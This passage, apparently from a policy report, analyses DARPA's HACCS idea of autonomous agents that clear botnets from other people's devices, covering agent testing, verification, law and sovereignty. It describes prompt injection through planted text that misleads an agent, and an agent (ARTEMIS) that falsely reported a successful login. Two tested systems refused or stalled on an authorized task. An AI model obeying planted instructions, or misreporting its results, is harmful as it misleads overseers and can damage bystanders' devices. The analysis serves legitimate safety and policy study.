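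Its reports were less reliable than its rank suggests. Only 82% of them were valid, compared with 55% for the other ARTEMIS version and 57%, 57% and 80% for three other setups. Across all the AI systems, 27 of 41 reports were valid, compared with 69 of the professionals' 71. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK", a code for a successful request, but the server had sent it back to the login page. These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but a HACCS agent with the same weakness could have mistaken an ordinary program for an implant and attacked it.

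The researchers barred the agents from touching any system outside the listed subnets, including those of external suppliers and cloud services, and from causing outages, locking accounts or destroying data. A researcher watched every session, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. Lin and colleagues saw no agent break these limits. This is encouraging but comes from only a handful of sessions, and three of the systems found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled early.

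The researchers could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its computer or cutting that computer's connection. They had these options because the agent ran on a machine they controlled and reached into the network from there. A HACCS agent would run on a device owner's router or PC, where its operators would have none of these options unless they had built in a remote channel.

### Verifying an agent that has learned

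A learned agent is much harder to verify than the agents DARPA described in its targets. In a conventional program, engineers can point to the instructions that choose the next device. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues explain in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that an agent trained by trial and error stores its policy in the numerical weights of a neural network, which are hard to interpret. "95% of code verified" would mean little for such an agent, because engineers could prove every line of the program that runs the network correct and still not know what the agent will do.

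Learned behavior may also fail to carry over to new networks. Many of these agents accept a description of the network in one fixed size, so a team must retrain them for a network with a different size or structure. HACCS agents would have encountered a new structure in almost every home. Language models are more flexible, but they take in commands and ordinary text as one stream, and Dotterrer and colleagues write that no principled mechanism lets a model tell them apart. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a file or web page that the model will read. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research from 2025 that defeated 12 published defenses with success rates above 90%.

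This weakness would have been serious for HACCS because the botnet's operator controls the infected PC and therefore much of what an agent would read there. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes defenders who already use the method, planting misleading text to change what attacking agents do. A botnet operator could leave a note saying that the implant is a backup tool and the antivirus program is the real malware.

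One response is to verify a barrier around the model, since nobody can verify the model itself. The model proposes an action, and a small conventional program checks it against the rules of operation and blocks anything forbidden. Engineers can prove this program correct with the methods DARPA wanted for TA3. Planted text might still fool the model, but the barrier would keep the agent off excluded addresses. It would not stop the agent from ending the wrong program on a PC if the rules allow it to end programs.

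Later research has tried to assess such choices while the agent is running. SoS-VO's *Supply Chain Dilemmas* describes DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which sought "continual assurance" for systems that learn. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* describes a project to build cyber-defense agents from behavior trees, branching plans of conditions and actions that people can read more easily than neural network weights. The team is also developing ways to measure how much confidence an agent's actions deserve, and plans to evaluate the agents in a simulator and in a test network built under DARPA's CASTLE program. Rules based on such a measure could require an agent to leave a suspicious program alone unless confidence in the agent's action passes a set threshold.

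## Owners' consent and legal authority to enter their networks

DARPA's solicitation required HACCS to work without owners' knowledge or help. The same passage asked for it to operate "in accordance with appropriate privacy and other legal authorities". Since the agents could not depend on owners' permission, their operators would need legal authority from a court, a statute or a government order.

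Whether an agent harms the owner, whether the owner has consented and whether the operator has legal authority are separate questions, and the engineering in HACCS dealt mainly with the first. An agent can clean a PC without damaging it and still have entered without the owner's consent. A technician the owner invited can break the router. Police with a warrant can lawfully enter against the owner's will and do a lot of damage.

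### Law outside the technical work

One bidder asked whether DARPA was suggesting that real cyber defense requires authorization for offensive operations. Keromytis replied that doctrine, operational authorities and the legal framework were "outside the technical scope of the effort". The technology would go to partners who already had the authority to use it.

He had told the same audience that acting against individual infected devices was "risky and illegal for the private sector". In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. It exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but an agency still needs a separate legal basis for the particular operation.

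A research agency that runs no operations can reasonably leave questions of consent and legal authority to others, but doing so obscures important legal differences. When a bidder asked how the owner of a "target" network related to the owner of a gray one, Keromytis answered that there was no meaningful difference for this effort. An exploit works the same way on both, but a court or a foreign government would want to know whether the device belonged to the attacker or to a bystander.

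Some legal limits are easy to write as rules of operation. Engineers can program the agent to stop when a warrant expires, and if the warrant forbids reading personal files, they can leave out the code for doing so. Limiting the agent to US territory is harder. It could check each public address against a list of American ones, but such lists contain errors, and a laptop in Lyon can appear to be in Ohio when its owner uses a virtual private network. Inside a company's network, an agent moving laterally could go from an office in Chicago to one in Frankfurt, and the private addresses there might not show that it had left the country.

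Applying other limits takes judgment about, for example, whether the owner would fix the device if somebody called, or whether the botnet is about to attack a hospital or has been idle for months. An agent on a home router cannot observe most of the relevant facts. An official could decide such questions in advance for a whole class of devices and give the agent the answer as a rule, which works as long as the devices resemble the ones the official had in mind. Formal verification could then show that the agent follows the rule, but not that the official's decision was lawful.

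### The argument for entering without consent

DARPA's case for HACCS implies a moral argument for entering people's devices without asking, though DARPA never published one. Under this argument, the government may enter a device if the device is already harming others, its owner will not act in time, the agent will do almost no harm, and a lawful authority directs the agent. Firefighters may break into an empty house for much the same reason, to stop a fire from spreading.

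The claim about harm to others is plainly true of a camera that is flooding a website, but an idle implant has harmed nobody yet, and a wrongly flagged network contains no implant. An agency could address this by entering only networks it has seen attacking somebody or exchanging messages with a known C2 server, but it would then leave many infections alone. Uninfected devices are a harder problem. A HACCS agent might enter through a healthy router or use a printer as a stepping stone to the infected PC, although neither device is harming anyone. A family that owns all three may not care, but in a shared office they may belong to different people, some of whom are connected to the infection only by the network.

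Owners often fail to act because nobody has told them their devices are infected. An internet provider knows which customer is using an address, and it can send a warning or restrict the connection until the customer cleans the device. These steps are too slow during an attack, but many botnets last for years. Gootloader, which US authorities removed from a group of servers in November 2026, had been infecting computers since 2018. With that much time available, urgency alone is a poor reason to skip the warning, and a government that wants to do so needs evidence that warnings fail.

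Even an agent with a very low measured rate of disruption can harm people in ways that a crash test would miss. It has to search the network to find the implant, and may see file names on a lawyer's PC as it does so. Deleting the implant may also destroy evidence. A dental practice that never learns of an infection cannot check whether the attacker copied its patients' records, and cannot warn the patients. The operator could limit these harms by collecting as little as possible, keeping a copy of the implant and telling the owner afterwards. But to tell the owner, the operator needs a record of where the agent went, and that record would be a list of vulnerable homes and businesses that attackers would want to steal.

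Lawful authority means that someone accountable has considered the case, but it does not make the agent safer, and a court's authority generally ends at the border. The comparison with firefighters also fails here, because firefighters work in their own town and leave a broken door that the owner will see, whereas a HACCS agent could come from another country and leave nothing the owner would notice.

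The argument is persuasive when the infected device is in the operator's own country and is attacking others, and a tested method touches only the implant. It gets weaker as an operation takes on the features that made HACCS unusual, which were entering through healthy devices, choosing a route along the way and working abroad.

### Devices in other countries

Keromytis said that most botnet devices were outside US jurisdiction, so much of the legal question is international. In 2020, three American law professors wrote about autonomous cyber tools as part of a project by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. They don't discuss HACCS itself, but several of their examples closely resemble it.

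*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) argues that autonomy changes the legal analysis very little. People program an agent and decide to use it, so a state that launches one is as responsible for the result as it would be for a manual operation. Schmitt examines two duties, to respect other states' sovereignty and not to intervene coercively in their affairs. Intervention requires an intent to coerce, so an agent that only removes malware would rarely break that rule, and sovereignty is the bigger obstacle.

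Whether an operation violates sovereignty depends partly on its effects. Schmitt considers it clear that causing more than trivial physical damage is a violation. He writes that, under the prevailing view, so is causing a permanent loss of function or damage that requires repair or replacement. On this view, a HACCS agent that permanently disabled a router in Brazil would violate Brazil's sovereignty, but one that deleted an implant and left the router working might not.

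States disagree about whether milder operations violate sovereignty. France has claimed that another state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty exists for cyber operations, and *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (Corn and Taylor, 2017) also found too little evidence of one in what states do and accept as law. Schmitt thinks the rule exists. Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019) calls it unclear whether every unauthorized intrusion violates sovereignty or only those above some threshold. A careful operator would therefore have to plan for different answers in different countries.

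A state can also violate another state's sovereignty without damaging anything, by carrying out a function that belongs to the other government. Schmitt's example is a law enforcement tool that activates when it detects criminal activity, then tries to enter the criminals' infrastructure to disable it or gather evidence. Sending such a tool into another state without consent would usurp that state's exclusive right to enforce the law on its territory, however well the tool was engineered. A military operator might reply that its purpose was defense rather than law enforcement, but the two seem hard to distinguish when the target is an ordinary criminal botnet.

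Schmitt argues that an unintended effect can still violate sovereignty. He also argues that even a reasonable mistake about the facts should not excuse the violation, because the victim would otherwise bear the consequences of someone else's error, although the law on mistakes is unsettled. On this view, the United States would be responsible if a wrong fingerprint led a HACCS agent to destroy a foreign device.

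International law recognizes some justifications for otherwise unlawful acts. One is a countermeasure, which a state takes to make another state stop violating its obligations. If state B runs a botnet on infected cameras in state C and state A sends agents to disable it, the countermeasure may justify A's conduct toward B, but not toward C. If criminals run the botnet without any state behind them, A usually cannot take countermeasures.

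Necessity fits botnets better, because A can invoke it without knowing who the attacker is, even when A's action affects an uninvolved state. A must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, its action must be the only way to avert the danger, and the action must not seriously impair an essential interest of C. A botnet about to shut down a country's emergency services might qualify, but one that sends spam would not. A would also struggle to show that its action was the only way if C would clean the cameras when asked. C's consent would remove the sovereignty problem, but the cameras' owners would still not have consented.

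Schmitt concludes that autonomy creates factual rather than legal difficulties. That seems right about the rules, but the factual difficulties would be severe for HACCS. To apply these tests, an operator needs to know which country a device is in, what it does and what would happen if it failed. A HACCS agent might detect some of this only after entering the device.

### Proportionality and precautions

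Even a justified operation must be proportionate. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that a state responding to an attack deserves some latitude because nobody can match a response exactly to an injury. He draws on a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that the threat was not clearly disproportionate and wrote that proportionality can at best be judged approximately.

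In return for this latitude, Margulies would require four precautions wherever feasible. The state should map the other side's network beforehand, use more than one automated method so that one can catch another's errors, help repair collateral damage, and hold independent reviews of how its agents perform. He presents parts of this as still-developing law, and concedes that the duty to repair is the least practicable and the furthest from existing law.

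DARPA's fingerprinting work resembles the mapping, and its plan for outside validation is somewhat like the reviews, although validating a prototype is much easier than investigating a failed operation. The solicitation's technical sections do not mention repairing an owner's device. Repair might be the most valuable precaution for an uninvolved owner, and it is more practical for a router than for a military network because an agency could pay for a replacement router.

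The duty to map networks in advance suits HACCS less well. Margulies would even require states to spy, including by implanting malware in an adversary government's systems before any attack. In gray space, the same duty would require an agency to break into home networks to learn how to enter them later with less harm.

### What Congress would know

Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, worries about who can check the executive branch. Legislators may not know that an autonomous tool exists or understand how it works. They cannot weigh in on an operation that takes seconds, and may struggle to reconstruct it afterwards. Ordinary secrecy already hindered Congress, which needed months to obtain a classified presidential policy on how the government approves offensive cyber operations. Deeks also warns that an automatic response to an attack routed through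 a botnet may hit the botnet's unwitting victims, and that a state that suddenly finds itself under attack may retaliate.

US law gives the military some authority in advance. A 2018 statute lets the president and defense secretary authorize action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt systematic campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks points out that the government must first identify the source of an attack, which limits its ability to rely on this law for autonomous responses. A HACCS operation against a criminal botnet of unknown origin would need another legal basis, perhaps the president's own constitutional powers.

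The military must also tell the congressional defense committees within 48 hours about certain operations, including those with a medium or high probability of collateral effects, detection or political retaliation. An agency using a tool like HACCS could therefore be less likely to file a prompt report the safer it believed its agents to be, although the committees also receive quarterly briefings on offensive and significant defensive operations.

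Deeks proposes that legislatures build their technical expertise and set legal limits on autonomous tools, and that civilian officials and lawyers from several agencies help write the rules for using them. For HACCS, this would have meant involving those officials and lawyers while engineers were still encoding the rules of operation.

### Removals that US courts approved

US law enforcement has removed malware from other people's computers several times with court permission. These operations show how the idea behind HACCS can be carried out lawfully, though there is no evidence that any of them used HACCS tools.

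In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, spying software used by hackers working for the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained access to the server that controlled the software. This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI sent to the infected American machines. The FBI had first tested the command and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents.

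The Gootloader operation of November 2026 covered fewer machines. The Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators had cleaned more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites, and seized the US domain names that criminals used to deliver and control the malware. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers, and ransomware attacks that used it had cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

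| | PlugX | Gootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania | Court authorization |
| Method | The malware's own delete command | Not stated |
| Devices cleaned | About 4,258 US computers and networks | More than 100 servers |
| Notice to owners | Afterwards, through internet providers | Help from the Shadowserver Foundation, working with internet providers and response teams |
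| Side effects | None found in the FBI's tests | Not stated |

The PlugX operation met DARPA's central requirement because it worked without any action by the owners. It also avoided most of the technical dangers in HACCS. The FBI needed no exploit, because the implant was already listening for commands, and it had no reason to explore the network or pass through healthy devices. This method works only when investigators control the C2 channel and the malware responds to a suitable command, and a well-designed peer-to-peer botnet may meet neither condition.

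The authorities cleaned far fewer machines than Gootloader had infected. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks malicious activity online, helped to identify infected systems and notify victims. So even in 2026, an operation with court approval and international support relied partly on the incident response that DARPA had considered too slow.

The warrants used to remove PlugX malware would be harder to adapt to a HACCS agent. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, instead of requiring a separate warrant in each. But the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. Investigators could describe the computers infected with PlugX by their contact with a particular server. A HACCS agent would decide which devices to enter once it was inside the network, so a judge would have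 to approve a method of choosing them, or limit the agent to devices that meet a fixed test.

### Japan's law and the 2026 US strategy

A law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 allows the police, and in the most serious cases the military, to access and neutralize servers used in cyberattacks. They need prior approval from an independent commission, except in emergencies, and must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad. The government scheduled these powers to begin in October 2026 and the whole system to be in operation by 2027. During the debate on the law, it cited necessity as a possible justification under international law for acting abroad, which would require it to meet the strict conditions that Schmitt describes.

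The Japanese system separates the people who carry out an operation from those who approve it, as a warrant requirement does, and it explicitly covers foreign servers. It is easier to apply to a few servers directing an attack than to a million infected cameras. A commission can examine the evidence about each server, but for the cameras it would have to approve a general rule and trust the software to apply it.

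In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration committed to adopting agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to expand both network defense and the disruption of attackers. Assistant Attorney General A. Tysen Duva said that the Gootloader operation had advanced the strategy, although the Department of Justice did not say that AI agents took part. Deeks's objections from 2020 apply to the commitment to agentic AI, especially her point that nobody in Congress can be consulted about a particular operation once an autonomous tool is running.

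Australia is also investing in autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* says the country must ensure that it uses them consistently with international law. For an agent like those in HACCS, some of that work would have to happen before launch, because the agent would find devices that lawyers could not have reviewed in advance.
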